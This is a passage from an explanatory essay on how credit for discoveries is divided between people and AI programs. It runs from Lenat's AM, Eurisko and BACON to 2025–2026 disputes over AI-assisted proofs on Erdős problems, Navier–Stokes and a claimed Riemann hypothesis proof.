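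More than 200 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided AM. Each had the form "if this condition holds, take this action", and the action might fill a slot, create a new concept or add a task to a list called the agenda. Every heuristic that proposed a task also had to include reasons for it, such as "a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting". AM combined the reasons into a numerical rating, with a bonus for tasks similar to the one it had just finished, and always worked on the highest-rated task. Concepts had ratings too, and prime numbers scored 800. Lenat had written the reasons and the rules for rating them, so AM's measure of how interesting something was came from him.

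Lenat tested how much the task ratings mattered by making AM alternate between the highest-rated task and a random one. This only halved AM's speed, but the program no longer seemed like a rational researcher to its user. Much of AM's apparent intelligence came from the order in which it did its tasks.

AM had no concept of number at the start. It arrived at one as follows:

1. AM tried to find examples of equality by testing pairs of objects, and hardly any pairs were equal.
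2. A heuristic applied to this situation. If ten times as many items fail a test as pass it, a weaker version of the test might be more interesting. The task of generalizing equality went onto the agenda.
3. AM's definition of equality was a small program. It counted two lists as equal if their first items were equal and the rest of the lists were equal, and it checked the rest in the same way until the lists ran out. AM weakened the definition by deleting the comparison of first items.
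4. The shortened program only checked whether both lists ran out together. It therefore accepted any two lists of the same length, and "having the same length" is a forerunner of the idea of number.

AM spent much of its remaining time on arithmetic. One of its heuristics was to look at the inverse of an interesting operation, which leads from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which leads from divisors to the numbers with the fewest, the primes. AM then conjectured that every number can be broken down into primes in only one way. In a couple of hours it had defined about 300 new concepts, half of them well known in mathematics.

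The heuristics may have made some of these discoveries likely from the start. Using prime numbers as his example, Lenat explains that one can assemble heuristics by working backwards from known discoveries to simpler ideas and writing down a new rule whenever a step needs one. Rules collected this way will tend to lead to the discoveries they came from. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight".

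Even so, AM did more than replay its programmer's thoughts. It applied the same general rules to many concepts, and a forward search can go wrong in far more ways than an explanation after the fact. But rediscovering primes with such rules is much weaker evidence of creativity than finding an important concept nobody has had before.

### What the published account left out

In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program of the same name as an example of a wider problem. They argued that AI researchers were building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas in them, which left others with little to build on. AM's published description did not fully match the program, so readers could not tell which techniques had produced the results.

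Lenat had described choosing the top task and carrying it out as "the whole control structure" of AM. Ritchie and Hanna found rules that seemed to need more than this. Some had conditions of the form "after trying to...", which only make sense if something keeps track of what the program has already tried. Ritchie and Hanna also asked where AM stored certain rules and when it used them.

Lenat conceded many of the details. AM did keep such a record, which his thesis had not made clear. The thesis listed more than 240 rules, but the code had only about 150, some of them very large, because he had often programmed several rules as one block. He insisted that the control structure was as simple as he had described and the complexity was inside the rules. He strongly agreed with the critics' general point about research standards, though he wished they had criticized someone else's program.

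Lenat also acknowledged that the parts Ritchie and Hanna had found obscure were central to AM's success. These parts wrote and tested tiny programs in LISP, the programming language AM used. AM's discoveries depended on detailed knowledge of how to write LISP code as well as on general rules for doing mathematics, though a reader of the thesis might have credited only the general rules.

Lenat had originally thought that AM succeeded because of its heuristics and eventually stalled because it could not invent new ones. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, he and John Seely Brown put more weight on the fit between LISP and mathematics. John McCarthy had designed LISP on a mathematical foundation, so it can express many elementary mathematical ideas in a few symbols. A small change to such a short definition often produces another meaningful idea, as when AM turned a test for equality into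 a test for equal length by deleting one comparison. In a language without this fit, most small changes would produce nonsense.

If they were right, some of the credit for AM's discoveries belongs to McCarthy, who had designed the language for other purposes. Lenat had not recognized this when he wrote his thesis. Programmers can therefore overlook knowledge built into their own programs, so even an honest list of what went into a program may be incomplete.

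The explanation also helps to account for why AM's early promise went unfulfilled. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared. For AM to keep going, the close fit between code and meaning would have had to survive as the program built new concepts on earlier ones. Haase credits Lenat with investigating the problem, since AI researchers usually moved on after a program's brief period of fame.

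### Eurisko's victories

Lenat designed Eurisko, AM's successor, to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. In AM, each heuristic was a single block of code, so a small change would usually break it. In Eurisko, Lenat spread each heuristic over dozens of slots, hoping that small changes would again give meaningful results. He applied the program to eight kinds of task, including set theory and designing fleets for a war game.

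The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion credits on warships under long, complicated rules, and the fleets then fight. Lenat entered the 1981 United States championship with a fleet he had designed with Eurisko. It had many small ships that could barely manoeuvre, which experienced players thought absurd, and it won. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, but Lenat and Eurisko won again.

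Lenat had been closely involved throughout. Eurisko tried out designs in simulated battles and changed its heuristics according to the results. After every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat went through the output, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone.

Lenat's two statements measure different things. If neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone, the counterfactual contribution of each was the whole victory, and the Shapley value would divide the credit evenly. The 60/40 split must therefore estimate something else, perhaps effort or ideas. Lenat's candour about his own role makes the estimate more credible than most, but he had no way to check it, because nobody entered a fleet that he had designed without the program or that Eurisko had designed without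 his selections. The victories are good evidence that the two together could find weaknesses in a rulebook that human players had missed, but they don't show much about what Eurisko could do by itself.

### BACON and the choice of data

Pat Langley, Simon and their colleagues developed BACON in the late 1970s and 1980s to find scientific laws in tables of numbers. Its basic method used three rules: report a quantity as a law if it is constant, consider the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, and consider their product if one rises as the other falls.

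These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. In the table, D is the planet's distance as a multiple of the Earth's, and P is the time in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
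| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program computes their ratio, D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That product rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies the two to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that BACON's programmers had already done the hard part. The program received a table of exactly the two quantities that mattered. Kepler took thirteen years, and he spent much of that time working out which quantities to compare and pursuing ideas that failed, such as fitting the orbits to the five regular solids. Chalmers and his colleagues thought he might have needed only a few hours if someone had handed him the table and asked for an equation.

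In 1990, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without telling them what the numbers were, and four of them found Kepler's law. Qin and Simon thought the result supported BACON as a model of scientific discovery, since people had searched for a formula in a similar way. Chalmers and his colleagues thought it showed how much easier BACON's task had been than Kepler's. Both readings are reasonable. BACON may well be a good model of how people find a formula once they have the right table, but the experiment, like the program, started with that table, so it can't show how anyone arrives at it.

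BACON also rediscovered other laws, including Ohm's law of electrical resistance, which makes it less likely that its programmers tailored the rules to Kepler's law. These rediscoveries don't answer the objection about data, because the programmers chose the relevant variables in those cases too.

### Looking for built-in knowledge

An outsider can start to find out what a program contributed by reading its code and the record of its run. Shrager did this for the Logic Theorist by transcribing a 1963 version and running it, apparently for the first time in over fifty years. The program proved 16 of 23 theorems within a fixed limit on effort. This confirmed that the published methods work, but it did not confirm the famous result of 38 theorems proved out of 52, because the 1963 version was a rewrite for teaching and Shrager did not have the 1957 code.

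Shrager's account shows in detail how AI systems helped with this reconstruction. He built most of it alone over many months, then got stuck on errors that did not crash the program. Google's Gemini found one of them. Anthropic's Claude traced another to the function that copies lists. Shrager guessed what was wrong with the function, and Claude confirmed the guess by comparing his code with a set of punched cards from 1962. A one-line correction then made the program work. Someone with only the finished program could not have recovered any of this. The conversations with the two models are public, though Shrager admits they were preserved haphazardly.

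It also helps to list everything people supplied: the starting concepts, rules and data, the order of the tasks and the language that represents them. Removing or replacing items and rerunning the program can show which ones matter, as Lenat did when he replaced half of AM's chosen tasks with random ones. Nobody can write a full list for a language model, because it may have absorbed the relevant ideas from its training data.

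A list of successes means little without a count of what the program or its user discarded. AM's discovery of primes and unique factorization looks less remarkable beside the 150 or so of its concepts that were not well known. For Eurisko, it would help to know how many heuristics Lenat removed, since each removal was a human judgement about which direction to take. The count should also include whole runs that the programmer abandoned.

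The most demanding check is to try the program, without adjusting it first, on a new subject that someone else has chosen. Eurisko's work in eight subjects doesn't meet this standard, because Lenat had to engineer suitable representations for the new areas. If a program fails in a new area, it may still deserve credit for its earlier results, but the failure gives some idea of how much those results depended on preparation by people who already knew the subject.

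## Disputes over credit and the origin of ideas, 2025 and 2026

Someone with AM's code could work out much of what Lenat had supplied, but nobody can do the same for a language model. When a model produces a proof, it is hard to establish whether the proof's ideas came from published papers, the training data or private communications. Mathematicians and AI companies argued over the origin of ideas several times in 2025 and 2026. In some cases the whole solution was already in print, and in others only the general method was.

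### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the database of Erdős problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had not known about. Weil deleted his post, and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck, who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in the literature.

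The model was still useful because it matched old questions with answers that specialists had overlooked, which allowed Bloom to correct his database. But Weil's post presented this literature search as a contribution to solving problems.

In Bloom's database, "open" meant only that he personally knew of no solution, but the word was easy to mistake for a statement about difficulty. Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and many of them attracted little interest. A solution may also be hard to find because its author used different terminology, or proved it while working on something else and never mentioned Erdős. Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their run on 700 of these problems. A problem's age is therefore poor evidence that it is hard, and a record of specialists trying and failing to solve it is much better evidence.

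GPT-5 had at least returned references, so Bloom could see at once what had happened. Feng and colleagues warn of a less visible problem they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing the source and presents it as a new proof. As with the solutions that Aletheia rediscovered, nobody can detect this from the log of the run. Other people can search for an earlier source, but they may look in the wrong place and miss it.

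### Ten results from Astra

In early August 2026, mathematicians raised this kind of complaint about ten results that OpenAI had obtained with its Astra model. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two of them. One improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of very high dimension. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected that the proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own in its paper. He considered this effectively plagiarism.

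The other result settled a long-standing question in group theory by showing that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that finite groups can't approximate them in a certain way. Its main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result creative. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. He objected instead to the press release, which originally stated that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI later corrected the wording and said that it took responsibility for the results and would make small updates to the paper.

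Nobody has shown whether Astra took Miller's argument from his paper or worked it out independently. The paper should be cited either way, because mathematicians are expected to cite a published argument even if they rediscover it themselves. But the difference matters for judging what the model can do. Even if Astra copied the argument, the proof shows that it can recognise where a known tool applies, while rediscovering the argument would show greater ability.

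### The unit distance proof

In 1946, Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had solved it, and quoted the mathematician Noga Alon, who believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

Points along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4² and the coordinates can change order and sign. If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of 5, those distances all become 1. Other distances give still more pairs, up to about

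n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The exponent gets closer and closer to 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount, and most experts probably agreed. OpenAI's model proved them wrong by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), nine mathematicians, including Alon, Bloom and Sawin, checked and simplified the proof and traced where its parts could have come from. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of ever larger number systems. For the construction to work, each system must contain many numbers of absolute value 1, because adding such a number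 to a point moves it by a distance of exactly 1.

A counting argument provides the numbers of absolute value 1. If a system has s suitable pairs of prime factors, and each pair can enter a product in k + 1 ways, there are (k + 1)^s products. These fall into h classes, so some class contains at least (k + 1)^s / h of them. Comparing one product in that class with each of the others gives a different number of absolute value 1 every time. The systems therefore need many suitable primes while h stays relatively small.

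Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose. Work by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees a suitable infinite sequence of number systems, and other mathematicians had already used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to control the primes, in a published argument stronger than the version in the model's proof. The model's proof was new in letting the number systems grow without limit and applying these methods to distances in the plane.

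Alon and colleagues write that the ideas can be attributed to these earlier authors "at least in retrospect". Finding a step in an earlier paper shows that the model could have taken it from there, but not that it did. The model's recorded reasoning provides some further evidence. It includes the possibility that the best arrangements might require number systems of enormous degree (a measure of size), and that these might be a source of counterexamples. Alon had already remarked on a connection between such problems and number theory, but the record at least shows that the model reached the central idea during the run.

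Mathematicians describe this achievement differently. According to MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*, the model worked with known strategies, and its crucial contributions were to suppose that Erdős was wrong and to put considerable effort into looking for a counterexample. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, thinks the proof shows that AI models can have original, ingenious ideas. The two descriptions agree about what the model did but disagree about whether it is original to apply known tools where few people expected them to work. Mathematicians usually give human colleagues credit for that, and the MAA column observes that a graduate student with the same proof would now be a celebrity.

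### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough. A proof of version A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, while a proof of C or D would show that it can blow up while a smooth external force acts on it. The related Euler equations are simpler and describe fluids without friction, and researchers often work on both.

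Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful strategy to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba. Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for a blowup, but Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation used analysis by hand. He and Córdoba built an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, called layers, and combined them into a flow that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined external force was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Scientific American reports that most experts left out the external force because they assumed it made no difference.

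**September 2025 to August 2026.** Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up this approach with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Both describe the work as a personal collaboration. They used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had verified it in Lean by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated version of the proof "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two men began to make it readable.

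OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of 1 to 5 September. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems. The model worked through many simultaneous agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages. Some groups of agents received versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D.

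After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents first found a blowup for the Euler equations without any external force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents completed a proof of version C, which also gives version D. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check the proof in Lean. Bubeck estimates that the computing cost several million dollars.

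**6 September.** OpenAI contacted Alpöge and Buckmaster to propose announcing their results at the same time. OpenAI says it had believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only then that their result was about the Euler equations. The two sides disagree about the conversations that followed. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that its model had simply been given the problem statement, and that he learned only later in the call that a whole team had been involved. He also alleges that Bubeck pushed to remove Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge works for a competitor (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit. He says the two sides were brainstorming options, and he has apologised for one remark, according to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.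 TNW had not independently verified either account.

**7 to 9 September.** Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results just before midnight on 7 September, earlier than they had planned, and OpenAI released its own about 12 hours later. OpenAI recognised the pair's priority for the Euler equations with a smooth force, but claimed priority for Navier–Stokes. It does not intend to claim the prize.

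### The question of private data

Buckmaster had asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on his Codex sessions or had access to them. He says that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer his question about training. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

On 8 September OpenAI stated that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considered it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, in a firmer statement to the New York Times, OpenAI ruled out any influence on the system, through training or otherwise, from the prompts Buckmaster had given Codex in the previous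 two months. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes that statement.

If accurate, the second statement rules out the most worrying possibility for the weeks in which the pair made their breakthrough. It mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, and it leaves out the preceding ten months or so of the project, to which OpenAI's first statement still applies. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reports that Buckmaster also publicly questioned OpenAI's sentence about training the new model since 28 August. A late August start date would not by itself settle the matter, since a model can learn from data that its developer collected much earlier.

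OpenAI's usual rules allow such training in principle. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the company may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but it excludes business accounts by default. The article adds that there is no evidence that the pair's private work was used to train the model behind the proof.

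The proofs provide mixed evidence. According to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said the model solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair's. The two Euler results are also different theorems, because only Buckmaster and Alpöge's involves an external force. However, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to theirs, which Buckmaster considered a red flag. He knew of almost nobody else who was trying to use a smooth force, and he did not think a model would arrive at that approach within days from the problem statement alone.

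The similarity may also come from shared sources. Versions C and D of the official problem mention a smooth force, and OpenAI says it gave those versions to some of its agents. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Two teams that start from the same papers will often end up with similar proofs, so a shared general method is weak evidence that one team copied the other and much better evidence that both drew heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called those two the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

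Buckmaster and Alpöge may also have contributed to OpenAI's result without supplying any of its ideas. A rumour that somebody has solved a famous problem suggests the problem is now within reach, and OpenAI says such a rumour helped inspire its effort. Without the pair's work, OpenAI might not have spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes that week. Their counterfactual contribution would then be how much sooner the proof came because of the rumour. It could be quite small, because OpenAI had a much stronger model and might soon have tried the problem anyway.

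### Records that could settle provenance

OpenAI holds most of the evidence that would resolve the dispute. The table lists the main records and what was public by mid-September 2026.

| Record | What it could show | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Written proof and Lean files | Whether the result is correct, and how closely it resembles other proofs | Yes |
| Prompts | Which ideas people gave the agents, including any hint about using a force | No, though OpenAI says it offered to show them to Buckmaster and Alpöge |
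| Messages between agents | When the main ideas first appeared, and which papers the agents were using | No, only the total of 2.7 million messages |
| Access logs | Whether any person or agent opened private sessions, and what the agents read online | No, only OpenAI's denial |
| Training-data logs | Whether the Codex sessions, or data derived from them, went into any version of the model | No, only OpenAI's two statements |
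| Timestamps on drafts, prompts and messages | Who had which idea first | Only the dates that each side has given |

The training-data logs could rule out training as a route if they showed that nothing from the pair's sessions had gone into the model. If something had, it would still be unclear whether that data affected the proof. Testing this directly would require training the same model again without the data and repeating the run, which would be extremely expensive.

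Buckmaster and Alpöge could also share their Codex sessions, which would let other mathematicians look for details that appear in both the sessions and OpenAI's proof but in no published paper. A shared mistake or unusual intermediate result would be far stronger evidence of copying than a shared method.

The unit distance proof is somewhat better documented. OpenAI published the proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning, and Alon and colleagues publicly traced where the proof's ideas came from. Because the reasoning is abridged, outsiders can't check all of it, but nobody has suggested that the proof drew on private work.

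### Two declarations by mathematicians

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026, raised many of the objections that people later made in the Astra and Navier–Stokes disputes. Its drafters warn that models often fail to cite the human work they combine, and that companies announce results in press releases that undervalue earlier human contributions. They ask mathematicians who use AI to make an active effort to find and credit the sources of a result, and to state explicitly in the publication when this isn't possible. This rule is sensible for a case such as Miller's, where a diligent search could have found the earlier paper. It can't help with private data, because an outside author can't search a company's training records.

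On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medallists published a second declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited other mathematicians to sign, and Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) counted over 7,000 signatures a week later. The medallists' main argument is that AI companies treat solved problems as a measure of progress, while mathematicians solve problems to understand mathematics. According to Liu (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, the medallists also wrote that companies had announced some AI solutions so hastily that nobody had time to write them up properly, identify what was new or cite earlier work, and that this had caused serious problems of attribution and plagiarism.

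Buckmaster and Alpöge's own papers support the point about haste. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he described as "AI slop", and blamed outside pressure for its early release. Competition can therefore make attribution worse even when researchers want to credit work accurately.

Some mathematicians disagreed with the declaration for reasons mostly unrelated to credit. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that there is a crisis, but thinks the letter could imply that mathematicians who care most about solving problems have the wrong attitude. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed with new methods, and that mathematicians can work together to interpret what AI produces. Neither argument removes the need to find out where a proof's ideas came from.

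Tao also worried that the Navier–Stokes episode would harm open research. In remarks reproduced by Willison (2026), he warned that a mere rumour about someone's work can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve the problem first, which gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising directions. If they stop, it will be harder to establish where ideas came from, because fewer will have a public date and a named source.

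### Who can be an author

OpenAI's unit distance paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Bubeck objected when the blog named the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof. He regarded the result as an achievement of the whole company and did not want to single out the people at the end of the process. The post agrees with him about this paper, but recommends that if OpenAI publishes it formally, the company follow the example of the ATLAS Collaboration's Higgs boson paper, which put the collaboration's name on the author line and listed nearly three thousand people at the end. It also recommends that OpenAI name someone to deal with legal matters.

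Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. A company can do at least some of these things, so listing "OpenAI" as an author is different from listing the model. But a company author fits less well with the Leiden Declaration, which assigns credit and responsibility to humans, because readers can't tell from a company's name which person will answer for a mistake.

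None of these reasons depends on how much the AI did. A person may have to be the author simply because somebody has to vouch for the work, as with the paper on eigenweights, whose mathematics came entirely from AI. Authorship therefore shows who is responsible for the work, but it can be a very poor guide to who contributed what.

A post on *Computational Complexity* argues that while a model is internal to OpenAI, the company is the natural author of what the model proves. Once the model is on sale, the post argues, it becomes a tool, and a customer who uses it to solve an open problem with a single prompt need not name OpenAI as a co-author. The same model could produce the same proof from the same prompt in both cases, so the author would change from the company to the customer even though the model's contribution was identical.

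In the Navier–Stokes dispute, Buckmaster says OpenAI proposed that he alone write the paper presenting its result and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had resolved the problem. He says he had not seen the proof at that point, and that he refused. If his account is right, the arrangement would have put his name on a theorem to which he had contributed, at most, earlier work on a related problem.

A paper can avoid this confusion by describing contributions separately from its list of authors. Alon and colleagues did so in their version of the unit distance proof. All nine are authors and take responsibility for the text, but they introduce the main theorem as the work of an internal OpenAI model. They also name the people whose ideas it resembles and credit Sawin with a simplification he found after reading the model's proof.

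## The Riemann hypothesis proof examined stage by stage

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has yet written a paper setting out who contributed what, as Alon and colleagues did for the unit distance proof. Alpöge released a four-page note and a very large body of Lean code. Other mathematicians have since checked, shortened and partly explained the code, so the later stages of the work are well documented, but the evidence for the earlier stages comes almost entirely from Alpöge's account.

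Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Riemann proposed that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, are complex numbers with real part 1/2. An equivalent statement is that there is a constant C such that, for every x ≥ 2,

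|(number of primes up to x) − li(x)| ≤ C √x log x.

Here li(x), the logarithmic integral, is a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate exceeds the true count of 78,498 by about 130, while √x log x is about 13,800. Under the hypothesis, the error stays within a bound of this kind however large x becomes. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, which determine how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

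### Choosing the problem

Alpöge chose the problem. He says he had planned since his student days to work on it decades later, and had tried to learn every tool it might need. As with the named conjectures in Tian and Narayanan's survey, the choice provides little evidence about whether an AI could pick good problems, because the Riemann hypothesis was already the most famous open question in mathematics.

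The decision to attempt the proof in October 2026 is more informative. Alpöge's note includes a timeline, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes as starting with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ending with the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge says he recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as a known technique with a crucial ingredient missing. He praised OpenAI for including the argument even though another method already gave a stronger result.

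OpenAI's release is public and dated, but only Alpöge can say how much it influenced him. If he is right about that influence, OpenAI's model also contributed to the proof, and dividing the credit between Alpöge and Claude leaves that model out.

### The strategy and Claude's suggestion

The proof adapts an argument from a simpler setting called function fields, in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Mathematicians proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis there long ago. One of the proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, limits how many solutions an equation can have. It constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and makes each of these zeros a repeated one. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros if a zero repeated m times counts m times. So if there are N solutions and each is a zero repeated at least m times,

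N × m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m.

For example, if the polynomial has degree 12 and each solution is a triple zero, there can be at most four solutions. The number of times a zero repeats is called its multiplicity, and the argument needs it to be high. Mathematicians can check multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says this is the difficulty in carrying Stepanov's argument over to the ordinary primes.

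Alpöge says he had the two of them working on a combination of two quite different ideas from a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem, and then guided them to the right situation for using it. It is clear from his account that he set the direction, but not who first had the two ideas.

Alpöge credits Claude most specifically with a later contribution, choosing the length of a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. They considered these lifts as a replacement for multiplicity because a chain of them could imitate higher multiplicity, but they had to decide how long to make it. Claude suggested √X for a weighted count of the primes up to X, so a count up to a million would need about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he added, "And yet, what else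 could it be?"

It is hard to say whether Claude's suggestion was a key idea or part of carrying out Alpöge's idea. He had already arrived at chains of lifts, working with Claude, so the suggestion answered a question that his strategy had raised. But he also says there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Other mathematicians can confirm from the Lean code that the proof uses such a chain, but to determine who proposed it they would need the conversations, which he did not include in the release.

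The timeline is slightly better evidence than memory alone, because Claude compiled it after what Alpöge calls a thorough search. Its end date also fits his statement that he finished late on a Sunday night. But he warns that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing an AI-written summary that "might make zero sense", so the timeline isn't independent evidence of who had which idea.

The generous credit Alpöge gives Claude is also hard to evaluate. People who credit a collaborator are usually more believable because they have something to lose by it. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so praising it also serves his employer. He insists that the obvious cynical explanation for the announcement's timing is false, and he may well be sincere about everything, but outsiders have only his word for it.

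### Whether either could have done it alone

*Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, said that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, goes further and argues that current AI could not have produced the proof without Alpöge. He quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy as saying that Alpöge made all the right choices at the right time.

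These opinions add little independent evidence, since outsiders knew about the collaboration mainly from Alpöge. Marcus also describes the guidance as lasting months, whereas the timeline covers 41 days. In the one earlier attempt available for comparison, made in the summer, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, although Anthropic reports that it found a new result about the zeta function's zeros. The failure suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but OpenAI's October results, which came after that attempt, may explain part of the difference.

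The evidence that Alpöge needed Claude is stronger. He admits to having little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, the highly symmetric functions that the later part of the proof depends on. If neither could have finished in 2026 without the other, each one's counterfactual contribution was the whole proof, and the Shapley value assigns each of them half. Over a longer period the figures could be very different, because a later model might have found a proof without him.

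### Writing and certifying the Lean code

Alpöge says that he and Claude formalized the argument together. The formalization has about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. Even if they had started on the first day of the timeline, they would have had to produce about 415,000 lines a day, or nearly five every second, so Claude or other software must have written almost all of it. This is the firmest evidence about Claude's part in the project, because anyone can count the lines, but it doesn't show who came up with the ideas.

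Claude's formalization was more than 30 times as long as Flyspeck's proof of the Kepler conjecture, and mathematicians checked it in about a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted on 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof met four criteria:

1. **The statement is right.** The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
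2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
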